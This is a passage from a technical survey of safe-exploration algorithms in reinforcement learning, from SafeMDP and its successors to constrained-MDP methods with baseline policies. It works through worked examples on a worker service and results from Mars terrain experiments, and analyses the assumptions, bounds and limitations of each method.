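Suppose that the worker service's safe seed contains only setting 2, and that a few measurements there give a lower bound of 4.5 GB on spare memory. Let L be 1.5 GB per setting. Settings 1 and 3 are one step away, so their lower bound is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 GB, which passes. The bound for setting 4 is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 GB, which also passes. The bound for setting 5 is 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, which fails. Settings 1 to 4 have therefore passed, although the agent has only run 2 workers.

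The test works well only if L is well chosen. If the operator sets L at 4 GB, the bound for setting 3 is 0.5 GB, and the agent stays at 2 workers until further measurements raise the lower bound there to 5 GB, which may never happen. An L that is too small is worse. Suppose the operator has forgotten that the fourth worker triggers loading a 4 GB index. A lower bound of 4 GB at setting 3 then certifies setting 4 with 2.5 GB to spare, and the service runs out of memory when the agent goes there. The failure probability δ accounts only for misleading measurements, not for this error.

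### Reaching a state and getting back

SafeMDP lets the agent enter a state only if the state passes the threshold test and is both reachable and returnable. A state is reachable if one action leads to it from the set of states already certified. It is returnable if a path of any length leads from it back to that set through states that all pass the threshold test. Because f is known and deterministic, a graph search can check reachability and returnability.

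In the worker service, settings 1 and 3 are one step from setting 2, and a single action leads back from each, so the agent may visit either next. Setting 4 passes the threshold test but is two steps away, so it can be certified only after setting 3.

Later the agent measures at setting 4 and obtains a lower bound of 2.8 GB. Setting 5 now passes the threshold test, with at least 1.3 GB spare, and "add" leads to it from 4. SafeMDP still excludes setting 5 because the migration is irreversible, so no path leads back to 4. More measurements cannot change this because they do not affect the transition function. The certified set never grows beyond settings 1 to 4, even if five workers would earn more.

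That protection depends on f including the migration. If f wrongly showed "remove" leading from 5 to 4, SafeMDP would certify setting 5 and the agent could migrate at the first opportunity. δ does not account for this error, just as it does not account for a wrong L.

A path inside the safe seed must also connect any two of its states. A single state with a "keep" action meets this requirement.

So far, safety has depended only on the state. Turchetta and colleagues extend the method to safety that also depends on the action by inserting an artificial state for each action available in each state. For example, an agent that adds a worker at 4 first moves into the state "at 4, adding a worker", which has its own safety value, and from there it can only move to 5. The algorithm then runs unchanged on the larger MDP.

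### Choosing the next measurement

SafeMDP ignores reward and tries to certify as many states as it can. Some measurements could never enlarge the certified set, so it considers only expanders, the certified states where a good result could certify a new state. A state s is an expander if u_t(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one state s′ that has not yet passed the threshold test. The agent follows the shortest path through safe states to the expander with the widest interval and takes one measurement there.

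Suppose the interval at setting 2 runs from 4.5 to 5.5 GB, and the intervals at settings 1 and 3 both run from 1.5 to 6.5 GB. The nearest setting that has not passed is 5. From setting 1, even the most favourable result would guarantee only 6.5 − 6 = 0.5 GB at setting 5, so setting 1 is not an expander despite its wide interval. From setting 3, the same result would guarantee 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 GB. The agent therefore adds a worker and measures at setting 3.

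The algorithm stops when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is narrower than a user-chosen accuracy ε.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of Turchetta and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- The MDP is finite and deterministic, and the agent knows its transition function f.
- The safe seed is not empty, every state in it satisfies r(s) ≥ h, and a path within the seed connects any two of its states.
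- The safety quantity is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L.
- The safety quantity has a bounded norm, ‖r‖² ≤ B, in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. The norm measures how irregular a function is from the kernel's point of view, and the agent must know B.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds σ.
- The interval width follows the formula β_t = 2B + 300·Γ_t·ln³(t/δ).

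Here Γ_t is the maximum mutual information between r and t noisy measurements of it. Turchetta and colleagues write it as γ_t, which is unrelated to the discount factor γ. Γ_t is small when the kernel implies that r is smooth, because a few measurements then determine most of its values.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, r(s) ≥ h at every state the agent visits. With the same probability, the agent certifies every state that it could safely reach and return from if it knew r to within ε, and it never certifies a state outside the true safely reachable region. It does so within t* measurements, where t* is the smallest number that satisfies

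t* / (β_{t*}·Γ_{t*}) ≥ C·N / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

N is the number of states in the safely reachable region.

The safety half of the proof is by induction over the certified states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value at every state and every iteration. Suppose this holds and all the states certified so far are safe. A newly certified state s has a certified neighbour s′ with l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. Since r(s′) ≥ l_t(s′) and r(s) ≥ r(s′) − L·d(s, s′), it follows that r(s) ≥ h, so s is also safe. Because a single event covers all the intervals, every certified state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the run lasts.

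For the other half, Turchetta and colleagues suppose that the certified set stops growing too early. The agent would then keep measuring the expanders until their intervals were narrower than ε. Any missing state would then pass the test, which contradicts the assumption that the set had stopped growing. The set must therefore gain at least one state in each stretch of measurements, which can happen at most N times.

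The formula for β_t makes the intervals very wide. With δ = 0.05 and an information term of only 1, the interval extends about 90 standard deviations either side of the estimate at the first measurement, and about 490 at the 525th. The bound on the number of measurements is even looser. For the worker service, with four settings in the safely reachable region, noise of 0.1 and ε of 0.5 (both in units of the prior standard deviation), δ = 0.05 and the largest possible information term, t* is about four trillion. The theorem therefore shows that exploration ends but gives no useful estimate of when.

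### The test on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues ran SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, divided into 1 m squares rather than the 20 m squares Moldovan and Abbeel had used. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but Turchetta and colleagues set a more conservative limit of 25 degrees, which allows a rise of at most 0.47 m between neighbouring squares.

SafeMDP requires known transitions, but the terrain is unknown, so the experiment puts all the uncertainty into the safety quantity r. The transition function treats Mars as flat, so every move succeeds. Whether a move is too steep depends on r, which here is the height difference between the two squares. A downhill move can be safe when the reverse move uphill is not. The rover can enter a crater only if it has a way out made entirely of moves that pass the threshold test, so the returnability test keeps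 it out of craters with steep walls.

The rover started on fairly level ground. One corner of the map had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not have left. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, went around the crater and did not try the hill |
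| Threshold test without the return check | Attempted no steep slope, but soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Return check without the threshold test | Treated every square as reachable, crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations |

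The comparison shows clearly what each component does, since removing any one of them produces the failure it is meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence of safety, because it covers a single area and the rover did not use the intervals from the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed the interval at √2 standard deviations either side of the estimate (β_t = 2), which aims at safety in each iteration only. If the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, a move whose lower bound is exactly at the limit has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe. The rover attempted no unsafe moves, but most moves on level ground are far from the limit.

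The experiment departs from the theorem in two other ways. The rover certified moves directly from the confidence intervals and used L only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also report that they had to tune the Gaussian process settings to get both safety and good exploration at a resolution of 1 m. An agent that must be safe on its first attempt cannot do this tuning by trial on the terrain it is about to cross.

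### Letting the reward decide where to explore

SafeMDP certifies everything it can, including states that no sensible policy would ever use. Later algorithms keep its safety test and explore more selectively.

*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) added an unknown reward, modelled by a second Gaussian process. Its algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and solves the planning problem twice, once optimistically, treating uncertain states as safe, and once pessimistically, treating them as unsafe. The agent moves to the certified state with the highest weighted average of the two values. If the values differ a lot, learning whether the uncertain states are safe could lead to much more reward. For example, suppose three workers earn 0.5 an hour and four earn 0.6, with setting 4 still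 uncertain. At γ = 0.9, staying at 3 is worth 5 and settling at 4 is worth 6, so the agent has a reason to gather evidence about setting 4. If four workers earned only 0.4, the two values would be equal and the agent would have no such reason.

On a 40 by 30 m map of Mars, SafeExpOpt-MDP collected a reward of 36, against 29 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method, 5 for SafeMDP, and 63 for an agent that knew both safety and reward in advance. On a larger map around Holden Crater, the scores in the same order were 67, 45, 0 and 458, so an agent can lose most of the available reward while it learns. Wachi and colleagues prove that the agent's own objective converges after enough steps, but not that the agent ends up with the best safe policy.

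They also set aside, in a footnote, hazards such as rocks and cliffs, which are either present or absent. All the algorithms in this line share this limitation. A Lipschitz constant describes a quantity that changes gradually, so a measurement gives some warning before the limit. A cliff edge gives no warning, and a constant large enough to allow for a cliff would prevent the agent from moving at all.

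*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, an algorithm that adds a safety test to any existing learning algorithm that ignores safety. The learning algorithm proposes a state to visit, chosen from those that might still turn out to be safe. If the state is already certified, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by how useful they are for reaching the proposed state, and measures at certified states where the results could certify the most useful ones. It continues until it has either certified the proposed state or established that it cannot do so at accuracy ε. In the second case, the learning algorithm has to propose another state.

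GoOSE can also expand the certified set in fewer iterations than SafeMDP, which adds only states one action away from the set before each new measurement. GoOSE repeats the tests until no more states qualify, so in the worker example it would certify settings 1, 3 and 4 at once. For a chain of m states where each guarantees the safety of the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations and GoOSE needs one.

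GoOSE has the same kind of worst-case bound on measurements as SafeMDP, whatever ranking it uses. In 64 scenarios on 16 Martian maps, however, it found a first safe path to the goal with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed. SafeExpOpt-MDP needed 38% and travelled a route with a much lower path cost. But it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step, and it is not guaranteed to find a path where one exists.

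Two of the assumptions become lighter. GoOSE measures distance between states with the kernel itself, and under that measure the bound on the norm also serves as the Lipschitz constant, so the user no longer has to supply two separate numbers. Its theorem also allows noise with no hard upper limit, provided that large errors are rare enough, and uses a much tighter interval, whose half-width is

B + 4σ·√(Γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))

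standard deviations, where B now bounds the norm and not its square. With B = 1, noise of 0.1, an information term of 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2.5 standard deviations. The SafeMDP formula gives about 1,150 for the same case at the hundredth measurement.

Even so, the GoOSE experiments do not use this formula. They fix the half-width at three standard deviations and omit L, because the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate. Their solution to the tuning problem is more convincing than the one in the SafeMDP experiment. The Gaussian process settings for each map come from 1,000 noisy measurements at random places, and a real mission could get such measurements from satellite images.

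None of these algorithms comes with a proof that the agent will earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. Wachi and Sui (2020) give such a proof for SNO-MDP in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The agent first expands the certified region as SafeMDP does. It then fixes that region and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise reward inside it, with optimistic reward estimates that lead it to try states it knows little about.

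However, the first phase can take very long, and the agent collects little reward during it. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early stopping rule. The planner constructs an MDP in which certified states give the lowest reward consistent with the data and uncertain states give the highest. If the best policy in this biased MDP still stays inside the certified region, no policy that leaves the region can do better, and the agent moves on to the second phase. A more practical variant weights each uncertain state by the probability that it will turn out to be safe. This variant loses the proof of near-optimal reward, but neither rule affects safety.

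On Martian terrain, with the reward of a fully informed agent set to 1, SNO-MDP scored 0.49 without early stopping, 0.78 with it and 0.81 with its practical variant. SafeMDP scored 0.34 and SafeExpOpt-MDP scored 0.59. SNO-MDP without early stopping therefore did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which it was meant to improve on, despite having a stronger proof. No method took an unsafe action.

The theorems have two weaknesses. First, the formula for the number of measurements includes the diameter of the whole MDP, which is infinite for the worker service because nothing leads from setting 5 back to 4. The safety guarantee still holds in that case, but the guarantees of a complete search and a near-optimal reward become empty, even though the agent would never go near setting 5. Second, Wachi and Sui rely on the same published bound as GoOSE but use the square root of the multiplier instead of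 the multiplier itself, which makes the intervals too narrow whenever the multiplier is above 1.

### Constant-time updates in CoLSafe-MDP

Updating a Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with the much simpler Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The resulting algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates r at a state by taking a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ of that state.

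Because there are finitely many states and distant measurements have no weight, the algorithm only needs to store three running totals for each state. A new measurement changes only the totals of states within λ of the measured state, so the time per update does not grow with the number of measurements.

The half-width of the interval at a state is

L·λ + (σ/κ)·√(2·ln((2S/δ)·√(1 + ν)))·√(1 + ν),

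where S is the number of states, κ is the sum of the weights of the nearby measurements and ν is the sum of their squares. The second term comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The first allows for the fact that the neighbours in the average may differ from the state itself by up to L·λ, and it never shrinks. In the main grid test, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 states, ten nearby measurements give a half-width of about 0.14 and a hundred give 0.10. No amount of data brings it below 0.08.

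This floor also limits the reward guarantee. Murali and colleagues prove that the final policy's value is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where β̄ is a target half-width that must be larger than L·λ. With these settings and γ = 0.99, this bound cannot be less than 16, while the highest possible value is 100 if rewards run from 0 to 1. A smaller λ lowers the floor but leaves fewer measurements in each average, so exploration takes longer.

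In return, CoLSafe-MDP does not assume a bounded norm. Its only regularity assumption is that r and the reward are Lipschitz with a known constant. Its bound on exploration time uses the longest shortest path within the certified region. That path has length 3 in the worker service, so the bound stays finite despite the migration. The bound is also far smaller than SafeMDP's. On the 400-state grid, with a target half-width of 0.10, the first phase ends after at most 38,800 measurements. The agent in the experiments uses the interval from the proof, whereas the earlier experiments all used a fixed width instead of the one their theorems require.

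Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP to SNO-MDP with early stopping on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
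| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The large difference in computing time follows directly from the method. The count of certified states is less credible. A 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe, so at most about 1,330 can be safe. The reported 1,979 therefore cannot be the number of distinct safe squares, and Murali and colleagues' claim of nearly three times as many safe states is unreliable. SNO-MDP with early stopping also leaves states uncertified on purpose when they are unlikely to improve the reward. It had one violation, and the fixed interval width used here, about two standard deviations, does not carry the theorem's guarantee.

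CoLSafe-MDP's advantage in reward was measured on one map, and Murali and colleagues had to choose new settings for SNO-MDP to reproduce its published behaviour. They also acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP needs more measurements than SNO-MDP. It suits a rover with a slow processor, but not an application like the worker service, where each measurement takes an hour.

The safety guarantee now depends more on the Lipschitz constant. Murali and colleagues argue that this constant is easier to estimate from data than a norm, which is reasonable, but they use the same L = 0.08 on Mars as on the artificial grid. With that value, the slope cannot rise from level to 29 degrees in fewer than seven squares. A sharp ledge would violate this assumption, and the agent could not detect the ledge before reaching it.

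### What every version still requires

| Algorithm | Where the agent explores | Required regularity of the safety quantity | What its theory adds to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP (2016) | Everywhere it can certify | Known L and bounded norm | The agent certifies the whole safely reachable region, to accuracy ε |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP (2018) | Where safety could raise the reward | Known L and bounded norm | The agent's own objective converges |
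| GoOSE (2019) | Towards goals that another algorithm proposes | Bounded norm, which also supplies L | The same region, explored only as far as the goals require |
| SNO-MDP (2020) | Everywhere first, or until early stopping, then for reward | Known L and bounded norm, with a bounded norm for the reward too | Near-optimal reward |
| CoLSafe-MDP (2026) | Everywhere first, then for reward | Known L, for the reward too | Near-optimal reward, down to a floor set by L·λ |

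All five algorithms need a safe seed and a known, deterministic transition function. Ten years of work on this approach have made it faster and better at earning reward, and have reduced what the user must know about the smoothness of r, but not what the user must know about the effects of actions.

Biyik, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, do not assume a known transition function. They use Lipschitz continuity to ensure that the agent visits no unsafe state while it learns where its actions lead. Their guarantee is deterministic, with no failure probability, but it requires noise-free observations and a single fixed result for each action. The worker service would fall outside their model if it sometimes failed to start a new worker.

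## Capping expected cost when transitions are unknown

SafeMDP and its successors can certify a state as safe because they assume that the outcome of every action is known. In a separate line of work, the learner starts without a transition model and estimates one from experience, while keeping the expected total cost of every episode under a cap. Because the cap applies to expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still cause a rare disaster.

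### The constrained problem

The expected-cost guarantee applies to an episodic constrained MDP, in which every episode lasts H steps and each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, so one episode can cost at most H. If π_t is the policy the learner runs in episode t, the requirement is

Pr( C(π_t) ≤ τ in every episode t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over one episode and T is the number of episodes.

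Suppose the worker service again has a cap of one hour of dropped requests a day. Keeping 3 workers leads to 0.4 such hours a day on average, while keeping 2 leads to 1.6 but earns more reward because it saves money. An operator who tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between the two has an expected cost of exactly 1 hour, and earns more reward than by always keeping 3. The best policy in a constrained MDP may therefore have to be random, as Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) note in *DOPE*. A planner that knows the model can find the best policy with a linear program much like the one Moldovan and Abbeel use.

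Some algorithms measure safety by adding up each episode's cost minus the cap, so an episode below the cap cancels one above it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learner can alternate between safe and unsafe episodes and still have a total violation of zero. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* with the example that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. The requirement above does not allow this cancelling.

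A learner that knows nothing about costs cannot be sure that its first policy meets the cap. Algorithms that guarantee no violation in any episode therefore rely on the baseline policy. If b is the known upper bound on the baseline's cost, the baseline margin is d = τ − b. According to Stradi and colleagues, real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that can serve as the baseline. They also cite a proof that, without some knowledge of this kind, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and have regret that grows more slowly than T, even when there is only one state. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the existence of a policy strictly below the cap and the learner's knowledge of one as separate assumptions, because a safe policy does not help a learner that cannot identify it.

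Since d must be positive and costs cannot be negative, the cap cannot be zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that a constrained MDP uses a cap of zero to require that the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that any positive cap permits some violations. The baseline methods therefore cannot impose that requirement.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A learner that is as optimistic about costs as UCRL2 is about rewards will run policies that exceed the cap. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces OptPess-LP, an algorithm that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

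For each state, action and hour, OptPess-LP counts the number of visits N and computes an uncertainty β = √(Z/N), where Z is a logarithmic term that depends on δ and the size of the problem. It then raises the estimated cost by (1 + H·S)·β. The 1 allows for error in the estimated cost and the H·S for error in the estimated transitions, since the probability of each of the S next states may be off by β and the rest of the episode may cost up to H.

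The learner also adds a bonus to the estimated reward that is 1 + 4H/d times as large as the cost penalty. For the worker service with d = 0.6, the bonus is 161 times the penalty. It has to be large because the pessimistic costs may rule out the best policy, and the learner still needs a strong incentive to try unfamiliar actions.

In each episode, OptPess-LP computes the baseline's cost under the pessimistic estimates. If this cost is at least (b + τ)/2, the learner runs the baseline. Otherwise it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. Policies close to the baseline become available first. They may take an untried action with a small probability, which yields data that lets the learner move further from the baseline.

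Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never exceeds the cap, and that its regret is of order H³·√(S³·A·T)/d for large T. The algorithm may first run only the baseline for on the order of H⁴·S³·A/d² episodes (for d below 1).

That first phase can be extremely long. For a baseline that removes one worker in the first hour and then stays at 3, with b = 0.4, halfway to the cap is 0.7, so the penalties along the baseline's path must add up to less than 0.3. They add up to 24 × 193 × √(Z/N), and with δ = 0.05 in a run of ten billion days, this falls below 0.3 only after about nine billion days. The phase is this long because the proof uses worst-case constants. Bura and colleagues, who implemented OptPess-LP, also found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches.

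Bura and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about the transition model. It searches over all models compatible with the data, rather than planning with the average of the observed transitions, and picks the policy and model with the highest expected reward, subject to the pessimistic cost staying below the cap. Because the chosen model may underestimate a policy's cost, they set the cost penalty large enough to cover the greatest possible difference between that model and the true one. A policy that meets the cap in the chosen model therefore also meets it in reality. This holds in all episodes with probability at least 1 − 5δ. DOPE's regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, and its bound on the baseline phase is smaller by a factor of S.

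One of their tests simulates a device that streams media. The state is the number of packets in a buffer that holds at most 20. At each of 10 steps, the agent picks either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baseline is the best policy for a cap of one use per episode, which leaves a margin of four uses.

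In results averaged over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the cap. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm without pessimism about costs, violated it by a large amount. DOPE's regret slowed towards square-root growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing in proportion to time. A less cautious baseline lowered DOPE's regret slightly. The baseline's cost is well below the cap in this test, so the test gives little evidence about how DOPE performs with a baseline close to the cap.

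Yu and colleagues found a small gap in DOPE's proof. The argument that the baseline phase ends requires that the penalty not grow as data accumulate, but DOPE's penalty can grow. A slightly larger penalty fixes this. Their algorithm, DOPE+, also bounds how much future cost varies, whereas DOPE assumes that future cost could always be as high as H. This replaces a factor of 2H in the penalty with 8√H and reduces the regret bound to order H^2.5·S·√(A·T)/d. When the margin is proportional to H, the bound matches the best possible dependence on H.

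The improvement matters for long episodes. At H = 24, the two factors are 48 and about 39, but DOPE+ also adds a term of at least 10⁴·H²·S² divided by the number of visits. For the worker service, this term is about 370 million divided by the number of visits. With the constants in the proof, DOPE+ would therefore start out far more cautious than DOPE.

### Mixing a new policy with the baseline

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, can try a new policy from the first episode without a separate baseline phase, because it runs that policy only some of the time.

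In each episode, S-OPS proposes a policy that has done well on reward and that would meet the cap if every cost were at the low end of its confidence interval. The true cost may be higher, so S-OPS also computes a pessimistic estimate w. It takes the high end of each cost interval, multiplies it by the highest probability of visiting that state and action that the data allow, and adds up the results, with H as the maximum. If w is at most τ, the learner runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline with probability

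λ = (w − τ) / (w − b)

and the new policy with probability 1 − λ, and keeps to its choice for the whole episode.

Suppose τ = 1, b = 0.4 and w = 2.2. Then λ = 1.2/1.8 = 2/3, and the mixture's expected cost is at most 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2.2 = 1, which equals the cap. A higher probability of running the baseline would reduce exploration unnecessarily, and a lower one would lose the guarantee.

On the first day the learner has no data, so w takes its maximum value of 24. The learner runs the baseline with probability 23/23.6 and the new policy with probability 2.5%. At this stage the new policy chooses actions uniformly at random. As data accumulate, w falls and the new policy runs more often.

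The cap limits the expected cost averaged over the coin toss. On days when the coin selects the new policy, which may be one day in three, the expected cost can be as high as 2.2, more than twice the cap. The guarantee still holds because the day's expected cost before the toss was 1. "No violation in any episode" therefore does not mean that the cost of each day's traffic will stay within the cap.

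S-OPS also works when rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, for example because electricity prices change. The transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay the same throughout.

### Why a small margin is costly

The mixing rule can also be written as λ·d = (1 − λ)·(w − τ). The left side is the baseline's slack, weighted by how often the baseline runs. The right side is the amount by which the new policy might exceed the cap, weighted by how often the new policy runs. Each day with the new policy therefore needs an average of (w − τ)/d baseline days to balance it.

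| Baseline cost b | Margin d | Baseline days per day with the new policy, at w = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 120 |

Regret grows on baseline days if the baseline earns little reward. Those days also give no information about states the baseline never visits, so w stays high for longer, which keeps the share of baseline days high.

Stradi and colleagues originally bounded the regret of S-OPS by order √T/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to √T/d without changing the mixing rule. They track how often the new policy actually runs, instead of assuming, as the original proof did, that it always runs as rarely as on the first day.

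### Finding a better baseline first

The baseline an operator can justify from its records may be much worse than the safest policy available. Suppose the records support only b = 0.95, while a policy the learner has not yet found has an expected cost of 0.1. Then d = 0.05 and the Slater margin ρ is 0.9. With w = 2.2, S-OPS would need 24 baseline days for every day of exploration.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS looks for that baseline before it tries to earn reward. It repeats four steps:

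1. Using the low end of every cost interval, find the policy that appears to have the largest margin. With high probability, the margin computed this way is at least ρ.
2. Using the high end, compute a margin that the same policy is sure to have.
3. If the sure margin is at least half the optimistic one, stop and make this policy the new baseline. If the original baseline already passes this test, keep it.
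4. Otherwise mix the policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule until it has run once, then update the estimates.

The search ends if, for instance, the optimistic margin is 0.96 and the sure margin is 0.48. At w = 2.2, the new baseline needs 2.5 baseline days for each day of exploration, compared with 24 for the old one. MA-OPS then switches to S-OPS for the remaining episodes.

The mixing rule applies during the search as well, so the cap holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The search lasts on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and the total regret is of order

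√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

where both expressions leave out logarithms and factors that depend on H, S and A. For T = 10,000, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, this comes to about 133, while the S-OPS expression √T/d comes to 2,000. The poor baseline now adds a fixed amount to the regret and no longer multiplies the part that grows.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve the dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. The hard cases in their proof have one state, one step per episode and three actions.

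The term 1/(dρ) comes from a problem with three actions, a baseline and two that earn more. One of those two has a cost ρ below the cap and the other has a cost above it, but the learner does not know which is which. To be safe either way, it can choose them with a combined probability of only about d/ρ. Each trial of one of them provides information of order ρ², so an episode provides about dρ on average. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the two apart, and loses reward in almost all of them. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 episodes.

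The term √T/ρ comes from a high-reward action whose cost is either exactly at the cap or above it by about 1/√T. The learner cannot reliably distinguish the two cases within T episodes, so it must always behave as if the action were slightly too costly. It therefore has to choose a less rewarding action with probability about 1/(ρ√T) in every episode, which loses about √T/ρ in reward over T episodes.

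The factors left out of the upper bound are very large, and the hard cases have only one state, so they do not show whether those factors are necessary. Zuo and Stradi count each state once per time step in their theorem, so the worker service has 8 × 24 = 192 states. With d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, the full bound stays above the most any learner could lose, 24 a day, for more than ten billion days. The cap holds from the first day, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will earn a good reward within any period an operator cares about.

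### Learning without a known safe policy

If the operator has no baseline, the learner cannot avoid all violations. Several algorithms keep the total small, but they define violations differently and give up different amounts of reward.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the total violation below a constant however long the run lasts. It must be given a cost below the cap that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) obtains a similar result on average over a prior belief about the transitions. In both results, episodes with costs below the cap can offset episodes with costs above it.

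CV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, spends a limited number of episodes searching for a policy with a good margin, without regard to the cap, and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. The total excess cost, summed over episodes above the cap without subtracting for those below it, is of order 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the best possible margin. Ignoring other factors, that is about 1.5 if ρ is 0.9 and 10,000 if ρ is 0.1.

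FlexDOME, from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), tightens the cap by a buffer that starts large and shrinks as the learner gathers data. Its total excess cost grows at most logarithmically with T, again without letting episodes under the cap offset those over it. In exchange, its regret is of order T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. FlexDOME also takes as input a margin below the cap that some policy is known to achieve.

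Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, change the constraint. Their algorithm, SVAE, caps the average cost of each step, so a low-cost hour cannot make up for a high-cost one. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the cap and every state it can lead to still has a safe action. For example, if the new data layout works so badly that five or more workers always drop too many requests, adding the fifth worker is unsafe even if the migration itself drops none. SVAE requires only that some safe policy exists, but its total violation can grow in proportion to √T.

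| Algorithm | What the learner needs beforehand | Excess cost while learning | Regret, for margins below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ | Baseline and its cost | None | √T/d + 1/d² |
| S-OPS | Baseline and a bound on its cost | None | √T/d |
| MA-OPS | Baseline and a bound on its cost | None | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
| CV-OPS | A policy below the cap exists | Total of order 1/ρ⁴ | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
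| FlexDOME | A margin that some policy achieves | Total nearly constant | T^(5/6) |
| SVAE (cap on each step) | A safe policy exists | Total of order √T | √T |

"None" in the table means that the expected cost never exceeds the cap, with probability at least 1 − δ (1 − 5δ for DOPE).

Some safety guarantees cover only the final policy. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show that a learner needs on the order of S·A·H³/ε² episodes to return a policy within ε of the best if that policy may exceed the cap by ε, and on the order of S·A·H⁵/(ε²ρ²) if it must not exceed the cap at all. For the worker service with ρ = 0.9, a final policy with no violation takes about 700 times as many episodes. The learner may exceed the cap during those episodes, so the result suits training on a test copy.

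### What the restart assumption provides

All the algorithms in the table need each episode to start afresh. Each step costs at most 1, so an episode costs at most H. If an episode is one day and H = 24, a mistake therefore costs at most 24 and doesn't affect the state in which the next day starts.

If the worker service starts the day at 4 workers, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random has about an 84% chance of adding a fifth worker within 24 hours. S-OPS runs such a policy on the first day with probability 2.5%, so the chance of migrating that day is about 2%. On the test copy, this can cause at most one bad day.

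On the live service, the baseline, which keeps 3 workers, cannot run the next day. The bound b = 0.4 applies only to days that begin at 4 workers, so the mixing rule has no safe policy to mix with and the guarantee no longer holds. The migration day could have zero cost, so the problem might not show up in the cost data. An operator could assign a cost to the migration, but costs cannot exceed 1 per step, and the guarantee would still depend on the next day starting at 4 workers.

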